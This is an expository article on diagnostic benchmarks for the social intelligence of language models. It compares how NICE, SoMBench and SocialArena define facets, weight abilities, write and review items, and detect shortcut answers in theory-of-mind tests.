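# Diagnostic benchmarks for the social intelligence of language models

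## What social intelligence is and what a single score hides

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act appropriately around them. Psychologists have tried to measure it in humans for about a century, with mixed success. More recently, computer scientists have tried to measure it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to every model under the same conditions. Most benchmarks produce a single score, often the share of correct answers. A diagnostic benchmark is designed to show which social abilities a model lacks. A model might judge correctly how a colleague feels but miss what that colleague needs and has not asked for. A developer who knows only that the model scored 75% cannot tell which of these abilities to improve.

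### A century of definitions

In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) distinguished three kinds of intelligence: mechanical intelligence for handling things, abstract intelligence for handling ideas and symbols, and social intelligence. He defined social intelligence as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and added that it meant acting wisely in human relations. He gave the example of a factory's best mechanic who fails as a foreman for lack of it.

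In the same article, Thorndike made an early argument against single scores. He wrote that when people rate someone's intelligence, they unconsciously average that person's very different abilities. He charted the abilities of three people, with a line for each. Person A had the highest average, but B beat A on several abilities, and C, with the lowest average, beat A on two.

Thorndike's definition has two halves, understanding people and acting well among them. In *Social Intelligence*, a review of attempts to measure the ability, Weis and Süß (2005) found that most later psychologists kept only one half. Some defined social intelligence as getting along with others, and some as judging feelings, moods and motives correctly. The choice matters because a person or model can be better at one half than the other. In *SI-Bench*, Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) gave eight language models and one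 human expert 312 real chat conversations, each of which broke off at an awkward moment. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 out of 10 for explaining the other person's motivation, and the expert scored 5.68. The expert did better on the reply itself, scoring 6.40 to Gemini's 5.94. One expert is weak evidence about people in general, and the models' longer explanations may have helped their scores. Still, a test of understanding alone would have put Gemini well ahead.

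A more basic difficulty with the early tests for humans was that they did not clearly measure a separate social ability. Scores on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated with verbal intelligence at up to 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement), while Weis and Süß found no evidence that they agreed with other measures of social intelligence. Weis and Süß also review a 1978 study by Keating, in which three written social tests agreed with one another no better than they agreed with academic tests. Thorndike had expected trouble of this kind. He doubted that pictures could stand in for real people, and thought that most social abilities appear only in a genuine situation, where people have time to adapt and can use face, voice and gesture. *Social Intelligence* (2019), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, still treats it as an open question whether social intelligence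 is a separate kind of intelligence or general intelligence applied to social situations.

Much of the understanding half is called theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, know, intend or feel. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief story. Anna puts her umbrella in the cupboard and leaves the room. While she is out, Ben moves the umbrella to the car. Where will Anna look for it when she comes back? The correct answer is the cupboard, because she did not see Ben move it. Anyone who answers "in the car" has confused where the umbrella is with where Anna believes it is. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *ToMBench* that GPT-4 beat human participants on stories of this pattern but trailed them by ten percentage points over the full set of theory-of-mind tasks. They attribute its success on these stories to how little the pattern varies and how many such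 stories models see in training.

### The terms of a diagnosis

The umbrella story and its question form an item, which is one test question with its scenario, answer options and key. The key is the answer or ranking scored as correct. The umbrella item's key follows logically from the story, but for many social items the key rests on judgement. In *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024), four people spread points over the possible responses to dilemmas such as a relative's request for money when you are short of it yourself. The response with the highest average became the key.

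Test items are meant to measure a construct, an ability that researchers can't observe directly and infer from answers. Theory of mind is a construct, and so is social intelligence as a whole. Psychologists usually assume that the construct causes the answers. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that applies psychological testing to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the word more cautiously, to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and make no claim about a mental state behind it. That weaker sense is enough for diagnosis, where the main aim is to predict where the model will go wrong next.

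Social intelligence is broad, so benchmarks divide it into smaller abilities, though they do so differently. A facet is the smallest social ability to which a benchmark assigns an error, such as reading an unstated need, and a dimension is a group of related facets, such as communication. In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a literature review and several rounds of expert judgement to define 11 dimensions and 34 facets. *ZenGen* (2026) presents a family of language models along with SoMBench, a benchmark with 3 dimensions, 17 sub-dimensions and 71 types of task. A model's error profile is the pattern of its errors across facets or dimensions, and two models that make the same number of errors can have quite different profiles.

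### Tests of one ability, and role-play

Two kinds of benchmark came before the diagnostic ones. The older kind tests a single, fairly well-defined ability with short questions. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) has about 38,000 questions on social common sense, each with three answer options. In one, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model has to say whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The best model of the time scored 64.5%, and people scored 84.4%. ToMBench (Chen and colleagues) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering 31 theory-of-mind abilities, including recognising white lies and faux pas. EmoBench has 400 questions. In half of them, the model has to identify a person's emotion and then its cause, and in the rest, the best thing to do or say in a dilemma.

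Results from such tests are comparatively easy to interpret. ToMBench even reports a separate score for each ability it tests, which gives something like a profile of a model's theory of mind. But these benchmarks are narrow, and none of them shows whether a model can keep a secret while bargaining or stay in one role through a long conversation.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argued in *SOTOPIA* that tests without interaction evaluate social intelligence poorly, and built a role-play environment. Two characters, each with a private goal, alternate in talking and acting for up to 20 turns. In one of the 90 scenarios, a man offers an antique chair for $100. The buyer aims to pay $80, the seller aims to get $90, and neither knows the other's goal. Human judges or GPT-4 then rate each character on seven scales. Papers that use the benchmark, such as *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy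 Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), average these ratings into one overall score.

This is much closer to social life, which makes a failure hard to trace. Suppose the model plays the seller and lets the chair go for $80. It may have misjudged how much the buyer wanted the chair. It may have judged this correctly but argued badly, or given way to preserve good relations. The buyer may also have been stubborn, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the best move depends on how the partner behaves. Any of these could explain a low score for reaching the goal.

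### Why adding up the tests gives no profile

Qi and colleagues argue that running several single-ability tests and comparing the results is not an adequate remedy. The details of the tests support their reasoning, which is that the tests differ in their constructs, formats, metrics and standards of validation.

A score of 50% would be mediocre on one test and respectable on another, because question format affects the score a model would get by guessing. On Social IQa, 50% is 17 points above guessing. ToMBench mixes yes/no questions with four-option questions, so guessing scores between 25% and 50%. The emotional-understanding questions in EmoBench require two right answers, the emotion and its cause, so guessing scores far lower.

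Metrics can differ even within one study. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, scored the recognition of emotions and reasoning about them by accuracy. They scored open-ended dialogue with Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses against each other. In Chinese, GPT-5 came second of nine models on the accuracy items, with 63.0%, and last in dialogue, with a rating of 825. These scores can't show how much worse GPT-5 is at dialogue than at recognising emotions, because they have no common unit. Accuracy counts correct answers, while an Elo rating shows only how a model compares with the other eight.

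The answer keys also differ in authority. Social IQa uses a majority vote of crowd workers, ToMBench uses agreement among authors trained by psychologists, and the EmoBench dilemmas use averaged preferences. An answer that differs from the key may therefore be a mistake on one test and a minority view on another. All three benchmarks also include questions about emotions, so a sum of their scores would count emotions three times and omit bargaining.

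Even so, averages across benchmarks are common. The results table in *ZenGen* gives one model an average of 68.7 over five benchmarks, with scores ranging from 47.3 on SoMBench to 83.7 on FANToM, another theory-of-mind test. It is unclear from these figures alone how much of the 36-point gap is due to the model's abilities and how much to the difficulty of the two tests.

### Two models with almost the same total

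Qi and colleagues avoid many of these obstacles by giving all 137 NICE items the same format and validation procedure. Each item describes a situation in Chinese, and the model ranks three possible responses from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order matches the key. In April 2026 they tested five leading models three times each, and 14 adults for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by only one correct answer out of 411 across the three runs.

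| Share of correct rankings | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 137 items | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.704 |
| Observational imitation (12 items) | 0.556 | 0.722 | 0.607 |
| Self-consistency (12 items) | 0.806 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

Observational imitation means learning how people behave and what they expect of a social role by watching others. Self-consistency means keeping one's role, personality and way of speaking stable. The total scores give no reason to prefer GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but the scores on these two abilities do. Taken at face value, they suggest that a company that wants a companion with a steady personality should choose GPT-5.5, and a company whose product has to pick up the habits of a new group should choose Gemini. On imitation, Gemini scores above the human average and GPT-5.5 scores below it.

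These gaps may be misleading, however, because each dimension has only 12 items. The gap on observational imitation is two items, and the gap on self-consistency is slightly less. The three runs add little information because they repeat the same questions. A different set of 12 questions might have closed the imitation gap or doubled it, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 is the weaker imitator.

### What a diagnosis has to establish

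GPT-5.5 got about five of the 12 imitation items wrong. We can conclude from this that it is weak at observational imitation only if that facet exists, the items test it, the errors have no other cause, and there are enough items.

A facet named on a list may not be a distinct ability. If observational imitation is really just verbal reasoning, as the George Washington test seems largely to have been, the diagnosis identifies the wrong ability. Evidence from human testing is mixed on whether the facets are distinct. In work from 1995 that Weis and Süß review, Wong and colleagues could separate social insight and social knowledge from academic intelligence, but not social perception from social insight. Even facets that are distinct in people may not be distinct in language models.

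Even if a facet is real, a benchmark needs items that measure it. Qi and colleagues asked evaluators to rate, on a five-point scale, how well each item measured its intended dimension and facet. Observational imitation received the lowest average of the 11 dimensions, 3.8, which is above their threshold of 3.5 but well below the 4.6 for self-consistency. The imitation score is therefore somewhat less well supported than the self-consistency score.

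A model can also get an item wrong by misreading the scenario or by giving a defensible answer that differs from the key. NICE gives no credit for a partly correct order, so a model that identifies the best response but swaps the other two scores zero, the same as a model that misses the best response and puts the worst one first.

The fewer items a test has, the more its score could be due to chance. With 12 items, each one moves the score by more than eight percentage points. More items would make the score more precise, but they would not fix other problems with the test, such as questions that actually measure reading comprehension rather than social intelligence.

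## How the list of facets is drawn up

A diagnostic benchmark can report only weaknesses in the facets it lists. If the list omits deception, the benchmark won't reveal that a model accepts every lie. If the list splits one ability into two facets, a single weakness will show up twice. NICE, SoMBench and SocialArena (in which people compare models' role-played replies) each list facets of social intelligence, and the three lists differ a good deal.

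### From theories to a draft

Qi and colleagues began NICE with eight accounts of human social intelligence, including Thorndike's, Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, Simon Baron-Cohen's work on theory of mind, and the accounts of emotional intelligence by Peter Salovey and John Mayer and by Daniel Goleman. They also used four recent reviews of social intelligence in AI, and arranged all of this material around one of the eight accounts, social information processing theory.

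The psychologists Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge developed this theory to explain how well children get on with others. The paper *Cognitive Control Processes and Defense Mechanisms That Influence Aggressive Reactions* summarises the steps: a person takes in the cues in a situation, interprets them, considers goals and likely outcomes, selects a response and carries it out. Suppose a boy hits a classmate who has bumped into him. He may have missed the classmate's apologetic look, or seen it and still taken the bump for an attack, or understood that it was an accident and known no other way to react. The theory appeals to people who want to diagnose errors because the blow looks the same in each case but the remedy differs.

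Qi and colleagues reduced the sequence to input, output and feedback, and gave each a category of abilities. Input became social cognition, output became social interaction, and feedback became social experience, which means learning from what one observes and from how others react. A fourth category, social norm, covers the rules and constraints that apply throughout. In Crick and Dodge's sequence, people weigh their goals before they respond, but none of the 11 dimensions in NICE is about choosing a goal. A language model may read a quarrel correctly and argue skilfully, yet try to win when it should be saving the friendship. In NICE, that mistake would have to count against some other ability, such as managing relationships.

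The team also interviewed 10 experts about what social intelligence in AI consists of. They attached 1,256 short labels, called codes, to passages in the interviews and grouped the codes into themes. They report a kappa of 0.96 for this coding. Kappa measures how far coders agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The figure means that different coders labelled the interviews almost identically, not that the experts agreed with one another.

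### Rating the draft

Next, 16 experts rated each component of the draft from 1 to 4 for necessity, relevance and distinctness from the other components. Qi and colleagues summarise the ratings with two statistics. One is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is low when experts give similar ratings. It averaged 19%, below the limit of 30%.

The other statistic, the content validity index, is normally the share of experts who give a component one of the top two ratings. If 15 of 16 experts do so for self-consistency, its index is 0.94. If 12 do, it is 0.75. Qi and colleagues report 0.92. No share of 16 experts comes to 0.92, so the figure is presumably an average over components. Such an average can be high even when one component is doubtful, since ten components at 0.94 and one at 0.75 would average 0.92. The index also covers only what is already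 on the list, so an ability that both the theories and the interviews missed would not lower it.

Some dimensions remained in dispute. Five experts discussed them in a focus group, voted anonymously on eight issues, merged dimensions that overlapped heavily and tightened the definitions. The final framework has 4 categories, 11 dimensions and 34 facets.

| Category | Dimension | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
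| Cognition | Social perception | 12 | 14% |
| Cognition | Social understanding and insight | 12 | 22% |
| Interaction | Communication | 12 | 16% |
| Interaction | Emotional utilisation | 12 | 11% |
| Interaction | Relationship management | 13 | 5% |
| Interaction | Self-consistency | 12 | 5% |
| Experience | Observational imitation | 12 | 8% |
| Experience | Adaptive learning | 12 | 8% |
| Norm | Sociocultural intelligence | 12 | 4% |
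| Norm | Social responsibility | 12 | 4% |
| Norm | Moral and ethical intelligence | 16 | 3% |

Some facets reflect worries about machines more than theories about people. Social responsibility, for instance, covers both showing reasoning that humans can follow and protecting private information. These may not belong together, because a model that explains everything might be worse at keeping a secret, and its score on the dimension would then average a strength and a weakness.

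### How the weights work

Nine experts produced the weights in the table by comparing the components in pairs, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. In an invented example, an expert judges understanding to be twice as important as communication and six times as important as morality, and communication to be three times as important as morality. Each row of the table below shows how many times as important one ability is as each of the others.

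| | Understanding | Communication | Morality | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Communication | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Morality | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

One way to calculate the weights is to multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root, which gives 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38. Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives the last column.

Strictly, two of her judgements would have been enough, because twice three is six. The extra one serves as a check. Suppose she had said instead that morality is twice as important as understanding. Her answers would then run in a circle, and the same calculation would give weights of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29, which hardly reflect anything she said. The consistency ratio detects such cases:

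CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

Here n is the number of things compared, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. RI is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 when n = 3. Her original answers have a ratio of 0. The circular ones have λ = 3.73 and a ratio of about 0.63, so they are more than half as inconsistent as random answers. Qi and colleagues kept only the seven of nine experts whose ratio was below 0.1. The ratio measures only consistency, so an expert with odd priorities can still pass.

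The seven experts' weights change the results noticeably. Morality has 16 of the 137 items, so it makes up 12% of the unweighted total, while understanding makes up 9%. The weights reduce morality to 3% and raise understanding to 22%. GPT-5.5's total falls from 0.786 to 0.760, mostly because it scored only 0.361 on communication, whose share rises from 9% to 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total falls only from 0.788 to 0.781, so a virtual tie becomes a lead of two percentage points for Gemini. If the experts had given morality 22% and understanding 3%, with the other weights unchanged, GPT-5.5 would lead by 0.745 to 0.741.

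The company behind a companion app for lonely teenagers might care more about morality than insight, while a company building an assistant for negotiators might have the opposite priorities. The weights don't affect the error profile, since a score of 0.361 on communication is the same under any weighting. But Qi and colleagues also intend the weights to show which weaknesses developers should repair first, and for that purpose a developer would do better to choose weights that fit the product.

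### Two other lists

The SoMBench team took its list from the psychological literature. The benchmark's three dimensions are mentalizing, or theory of mind (7 subdimensions and 30 task types), strategic navigation of social interaction (6 and 27), and social norms (4 and 14). According to *ZenGen*, the three follow the levels of analysis proposed by the social psychologist Willem Doise: processes within one mind, between minds, and in the surrounding society.

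Doise in fact distinguished four levels of explanation. In *Levels of explanation in the European Journal of Social Psychology* (1980), he sorted 142 published studies by the kind of explanation they offered. Some explained behaviour by processes within the individual, and others by what happens between individuals in a given situation. A third group explained it by differences in social position, such as power, that people bring to the situation, and a fourth by general beliefs and norms. He later named these levels intra-personal, inter-personal, positional and ideological in *Levels of explanation in social psychology*.

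SoMBench merges the last two, position and norms. An intern may praise a director's bad idea because the director decides on her contract, and a guest may take off his shoes because that is the custom. Doise would explain the intern's behaviour by her position and the guest's by a norm, but SoMBench puts both cases in its norms dimension. Within that dimension, "power and institution" is a separate subdimension, so anyone using the benchmark to test whether a model understands power should look at the subdimension score rather than the dimension score.

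A deeper mismatch is that Doise was classifying explanations, while SoMBench is supposed to classify abilities. One piece of behaviour can have explanations at several levels, and Doise thought the best studies combined them. Nearly all the studies that used norms and beliefs as explanations also used a lower-level explanation. His scheme gives no reason to expect that anyone, human or machine, will be good at reading individual minds and bad at norms. *ZenGen* describes the three levels as depending on one another, which makes it harder to interpret a low score on just one of them.

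*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing benchmarks and defines social intelligence by three abilities. Role-playing is keeping a character's style, tone and other traits consistent. The paper includes it because people do this naturally and language models may not. Mental-state reasoning is theory of mind applied to oneself as well as to others. The paper divides it into intentions, emotions, desires, percepts (what someone can see, hear or notice), knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication. Behavioural reasoning is deciding what to say or do and how to do it well.

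Behavioural reasoning has no subdivisions of this kind, because Wang and colleagues hold that good behaviour depends largely on the scenario. They instead vary the scenarios along six features, including the type of relationship and whether one side's gain is the other's loss. SocialArena therefore treats power as a feature of the scenario, whereas SoMBench tests it as an ability. A SocialArena user could check whether a model handles power poorly by comparing its results in scenarios with a boss with its results in scenarios among friends.

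To get a more detailed list, Wang and colleagues had human annotators comment on models' replies. A language model then extracted the criteria behind the comments, and a clustering procedure reduced these to 100. A list made this way can include faults that no theory predicted, but it can also miss abilities that annotators seldom think to mention.

### One request, three lists

A visitor says to her host, "Can you close the window?" Taken literally, she is asking whether the host is able to close it, but her unstated intention is to get it closed. Each benchmark has at least one facet that covers the ability to recognise this intention, and two of them have more than one.

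| Benchmark | Dimension or category | Narrower heading |
|---|---|---|
| NICE | Social cognition | Social understanding and insight |
| SoMBench | Mentalizing | Intention |
| SoMBench | Strategic navigation | Communication |
| SocialArena | Mental-state reasoning | Intentions, or non-literal communication |

NICE and SocialArena both class recognising that "Can you close the window?" is a request as understanding, and closing the window or politely refusing as action, which is roughly Thorndike's division. SoMBench lists the ability to recognise such requests under two dimensions. The appendix to *ZenGen* gives "a request phrased as a question" as an example under intention, which is part of mentalizing, and "Can you close the window?" as an example under communication, which is part of strategic navigation. A model that takes such requests literally could therefore lose marks on either dimension,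 depending on which type of task the item was written for.

The same heading can cover different abilities in different benchmarks. In NICE, communication is mainly about expressing oneself: choosing a suitable style, conveying one's own thoughts, staying in step with the other person and remaining consistent over many turns. In SoMBench, all six types of communication task test interpretation, such as working out what a remark implies or what a pronoun refers to. A developer who used SoMBench to confirm a low communication score on NICE would be testing a different ability.

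Elsewhere the lists differ in content. SoMBench has five task types on trust and deception, which is not a dimension in NICE. Unlike SoMBench, NICE and SocialArena both test whether a model can keep its own character consistent. Learning from feedback is a dimension in NICE but is absent from SocialArena's definition.

The lists agree most on which mental states matter, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the lists share a source. Wang and colleagues took their seven categories from Beaudoin and colleagues' 2020 inventory of theory-of-mind tests for young children, and the SoMBench team cites the same inventory as a source for its taxonomy.

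### What expert agreement can show

NICE's procedure is the most careful of the three. It is good evidence that experts find the list sensible, and it probably removed some muddled or redundant entries. But the experts were judging definitions, so they could say that communication and relationship management sound different and still be wrong about whether a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Finding that out requires statistical analysis of models' answers, which a later section covers.

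The panels were not fully independent either. Qi and colleagues filled 40 places with 23 people. The interviews and the ratings took up 26 of those places, so at least three people rated a draft that their own interviews had helped to shape.

NICE and SoMBench both draw on decades of research into social cognition, but their lists differ in whether deception, power and learning from feedback have their own headings. If that research settled how to divide social intelligence, the lists should be similar, so at least some of the boundaries must be the teams' own choices.

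A list of facets doesn't seem to need to match any natural division to be useful, because a facet score can still be informative as a description of performance. Schools report algebra and geometry separately without insisting that they are distinct faculties of the mind. A helpline operator who wants to know how often a model overlooks callers' unstated needs can learn this from a good sample of such calls, whether or not reading needs is a separate ability.

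However, diagnosis usually involves a stronger claim. Saying that a model *lacks* an ability means predicting that it will fail on new items of the same kind while coping with items of other kinds. That prediction holds only if errors cluster by facet, which the 0.92 from NICE's raters does not measure. If errors do not cluster this way, a developer who trains the model on one facet may find that it improves on all of them or on none.

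### Putting the theory on a card

Every list of facets involves choices, and its builders could at least state them. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, argue that most builders of social benchmarks do not state theirs, and that readers then mistake a narrow test for a broad one. Psychologists commonly distinguish reasoning about beliefs and knowledge from understanding feelings, and count both as theory of mind. False-belief stories test only reasoning about beliefs, yet researchers have cited high scores on them as evidence of theory of mind in general.

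Their remedy is a short card to accompany each benchmark, with four entries:

1. the theory behind the benchmark, and the components into which it divides the ability
2. the components that the tasks exercise
3. what the model has to do, and how its answers are scored
4. what a score is evidence for, and its limits

In one example, a model reads a short description of someone's situation and picks a label for the person's emotion. The theory on the card divides empathy into sharing another's feelings, distinguishing oneself from the other, taking the other's perspective and regulating one's own emotions. The task tests only perspective-taking. A chatbot that comforts a frightened user and one that echoes the fear back could both choose the right label, so a buyer who read the card would know not to rely on this test to tell them apart.

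Builders don't have to list everything they leave out, because readers can find most gaps by comparing the first two entries. For NICE, they would see that the step about goals is missing, and for SoMBench, that Doise's third and fourth levels are merged.

The method depends on choosing the theory independently of the test. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues retrospectively filled in a card for Social IQa, the test of social common sense. They assigned it a theory whose three components are inferring motivations, next actions and emotions. The test's questions cover the same three things, so the card's first two entries match and no component appears to be missing. A broader theory would have shown gaps. The card's inventors accept that different people may complete the same card differently, and consider this useful because it makes the disagreement visible. They also concede that a stated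 assumption may still be false, and that the card cannot settle whether concepts developed for people suit machines.

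## How an item is written to test one facet

Each benchmark item should test only its intended facet, and the degree to which it does so is its construct alignment. Perfect alignment is impossible because every written item also requires reading. Benchmark builders therefore try to make the other demands so easy that a failure almost certainly reflects a weakness in the intended facet.

### From real scenes to written ones

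Real social scenes contain several cues at once, so the cause of a model's failure is as hard to trace as it is in role-play. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote scenes for NICE that were each meant to test one facet, rather than taking whole scenes from real life. They based the items on 18 existing benchmarks and 43 psychological tests and experiments. They report that 88 of the 137 items adapt existing material and 49 are new, although their breakdown by dimension adds up to 91 and 46. In that breakdown, observational imitation, adaptive learning and sociocultural intelligence have nine new items each, and emotional utilisation has none. The older tests presumably contained little usable material on learning from other people.

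The 137 items share 108 scenarios, and the 12 items on observational imitation share only five. A model that misunderstands one of those five scenarios could get two or three items wrong, which would look like a weakness in imitation.

Two researchers with seven or eight years' experience in psychology divided the writing. One wrote the scenarios and questions, and the other wrote responses in three grades. The best response suits the situation, the goal and the social norms. The middle one is partly reasonable, and the worst ignores key information or is inappropriate. Each item has three to six responses, and the test uses one from each grade.

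The bottom grade can reveal errors that a question about the best response would miss. In an item about a first meeting, all the models and people picked the same best response. Ten of the 14 people ranked a 180-degree bow last, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in every run.

### Three rounds of review

Twelve evaluators who had not written any of the items then reviewed them without knowing how any model had performed. In the first round, two evaluators with backgrounds in computer science and AI chose the best and worst responses for themselves and rated each item. In the second round, ten more evaluators with expertise in psychology and human–AI interaction independently rated the revised items. In the third round, items that needed further revision went back to the evaluators who had given them low scores.

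Besides rating how well each item measured its dimension and facet, the evaluators used the same five-point scale to rate whether its wording was clear and its key sound, and whether it was free from bias. Qi and colleagues call clear wording and a sound key "reliability", though this is not reliability in the statistical sense. The writers revised or replaced any item that fell below 3.5 on any of the three ratings.

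These items were checked more than those in most social benchmarks, but the fact that all 137 passed is weak evidence of their quality, because the team kept revising them until they did. Evaluators may also be inclined to approve a revision made in response to their own objection. The average ratings are more informative. Communication had the lowest average rating for clarity and soundness of the key, 4.0, and both the models and the people also scored lowest on it. Debatable keys could therefore explain some of that apparent weakness. However, emotional utilisation was rated almost as low, at 4.1, and the models averaged 96% on it.

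### A specification in four parts

The SoMBench team wrote a specification for each of its 71 types of task before producing any items. Besides the ability and the evidence a scene has to contain, it covers the wrong answers. A distractor is a wrong option written to attract a particular mistake, and the specification states in advance what that mistake is. The entry for second-order belief, or what one person thinks another person believes, comes to roughly this:

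| Part | Second-order belief |
|---|---|
| Target construct | Representing "A thinks that B thinks X" |
| Required evidence | Events that allow a reader to track the nested belief and predict behaviour from it |
| Distractor logic | An answer that drops a level of belief |
| Expected failure | Level collapse: the model can't keep one belief inside another |

Here is an invented item that follows this specification. Mia tells Tom that their meeting is in the library. She then moves it to the canteen but has not told him yet. A colleague who misheard the news tells Tom that the meeting is in the studio, and Mia does not know they spoke. Finally, the caretaker moves the meeting to the gym and tells no one. Where does Mia think Tom expects the meeting to be?

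| Option | What it matches in the story | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Library | What Mia thinks Tom believes | Correct |
| Studio | What Tom believes | Collapse to first-order belief, leaving out Mia |
| Canteen | What Mia believes about the meeting | Collapse to first-order belief, leaving out Tom |
| Gym | Where the meeting is | Confusion of belief with reality |

The main distractor is the studio. A model that chooses it accounts for Tom's false belief but not for Mia's ignorance of that belief. Choosing the gym is a cruder mistake, because that answer doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. SoMBench's specification conflates the two mistakes. It describes the distractor first as a collapse to first-order belief, and then as judging only whether X is true, which in this story would lead to the gym.

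*Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a typical story used to test children, with only two locations. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer, and Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't notice him. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is the drawer. A child who says "the toy box" might be thinking of where Murat will really look or simply of where the chocolate is, and the answer doesn't show which.

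Arslan and colleagues therefore used a version in which the children's mother later moves the chocolate to a TV stand. They tested 72 five- and six-year-olds, and only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% named the toy box, where Murat would really look, and 29% named the TV stand, where the chocolate was. With only two locations, both errors would have produced the same answer, even though they call for different help. A child who names the TV stand may still need to learn to set aside the chocolate's real location, while a child who names the toy box can already do that and needs practice with nested beliefs.

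The invented item still has flaws. The library is the first place mentioned, so a model that always picked the first place would be right without considering anyone's beliefs. A writer could fix that by varying the order of events across items. The second flaw is harder to fix. A model that misses the words "Mia think" in the question would choose the studio, and so would a model that processed those words but couldn't represent what she thinks.

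### Four questions and two kinds of rewriting

SoMBench attaches four questions to each scene. The first has one correct option, and the second may have several. The third asks whether a claim about the scene is true and why, and the fourth is open-ended. The four scores differ partly because of the reasoning each question demands and partly because of its format. The SoMBench team attributes the differences to reasoning, since the people and events stay the same. A drawback of sharing a scene is that a model that misreads it may get all four questions wrong.

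The team also controls each scene's length and point of view. If a scene has a first-person narrator, the correct answer must not depend on anything the narrator couldn't know.

A language model drafts each scene and its questions from detailed instructions, and reviewers use the faults they find to improve the instructions. The team then produces harder versions in two ways.

In the first, the questions stay the same and the evidence changes. The new scene should change the correct answer to one chosen question and, as far as possible, to no others. In the meeting story, Mia might overhear the colleague talking to Tom. The correct answer to the question about where she thinks Tom expects the meeting to be would then change to the studio, while the meeting would still be in the gym. A model that had only learned to pick the earliest location would now fail. The team generates 15 to 20 such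 versions of each original.

In the second, the scene stays the same and the question changes. A harder question about the meeting might be, "Which fact, if Mia learned it, would change her mind about what Tom expects?" The answer is the colleague's conversation with Tom. Learning of the caretaker's decision would change only her own belief about where the meeting is. This question requires reasoning about both second-order belief and a hypothetical situation. Making an item harder can easily cause it to test a second ability in this way.

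### Filtering and the human check

The team then tests the rewritten versions on several models and favours those that the models get wrong. For versions with new evidence, it calculates one error rate for the chosen question and another for the remaining questions. A version scores well if models miss the chosen question but answer the rest correctly.

Suppose that four of five models miss the chosen question in one version, and only one misses each of the others. In a second version, all five miss the chosen question, but four also miss the others. The second version is harder, but the first is probably the better diagnostic item because the second scene may just be confusing. To keep the selection varied, the team picks four versions of each original at random, with better odds for higher scores. Versions with new questions have no comparable check against general confusion. For these,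 the team looks for the highest error rate among those that keep the right format, have enough evidence and still fit their label.

After this filtering, fifteen undergraduate and graduate students with psychology backgrounds reviewed the items. Two students reviewed each item, and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers checked the scene, answered the questions without seeing the answer key, and then checked the key, the explanation, and whether the item fit the intended type of task.

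Reviewers accepted 3,034 of 3,484 items (87.08%) at the first pass. The team discarded three of the others and corrected the remaining 447, which left 3,481. *ZenGen* describes these items as expert-verified, which is a generous description because the reviewers included undergraduates. Still, answering an item before seeing the key tests the key better than rating it does, because a reviewer who has already seen an answer may find it too convincing. The 87% acceptance rate does not directly measure how often the reviewers' own answers matched the key.

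### Does one item test one facet?

Both teams rely on people to decide whether an item fits its label. These reviewers can judge what a question appears to be about, but they can't see how a model will answer it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, uses the term face validity for whether a test looks like a valid test of the ability. Reviewers' ratings are good evidence of face validity and of whether the items cover the important parts of the ability, but weak evidence that a wrong answer is caused by a weakness in the labeled facet.

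The clearest example of the difference is Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs up to the fourth order (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes). In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that one simple rule correctly answers 95% of the questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene. It ignores what everyone else in the chain believes, even though anyone reviewing a fourth-order question would agree that it tests nested beliefs.

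Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight theory-of-mind datasets they examined. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable, because a reader can often answer them by keeping track of objects and people. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable. Their main method takes few enough resources that any benchmark's builders could use it. They ask a language model to suggest possible shortcuts, apply each one to items the model has not seen, and flag any that scores at least 20 percentage points above both random guessing and always giving the most common answer.

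Even an item with no shortcut may be hard for reasons other than the facet it is meant to test. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates reasoning about beliefs from keeping track of events by giving models a reliable record of the events. With that record, the models had much less difficulty than their original scores had suggested. The tests still have some value, since tracking who was in the room is arguably part of understanding what they believe. But a developer who responded to a low score by training the model to reason about beliefs might be training the wrong skill.

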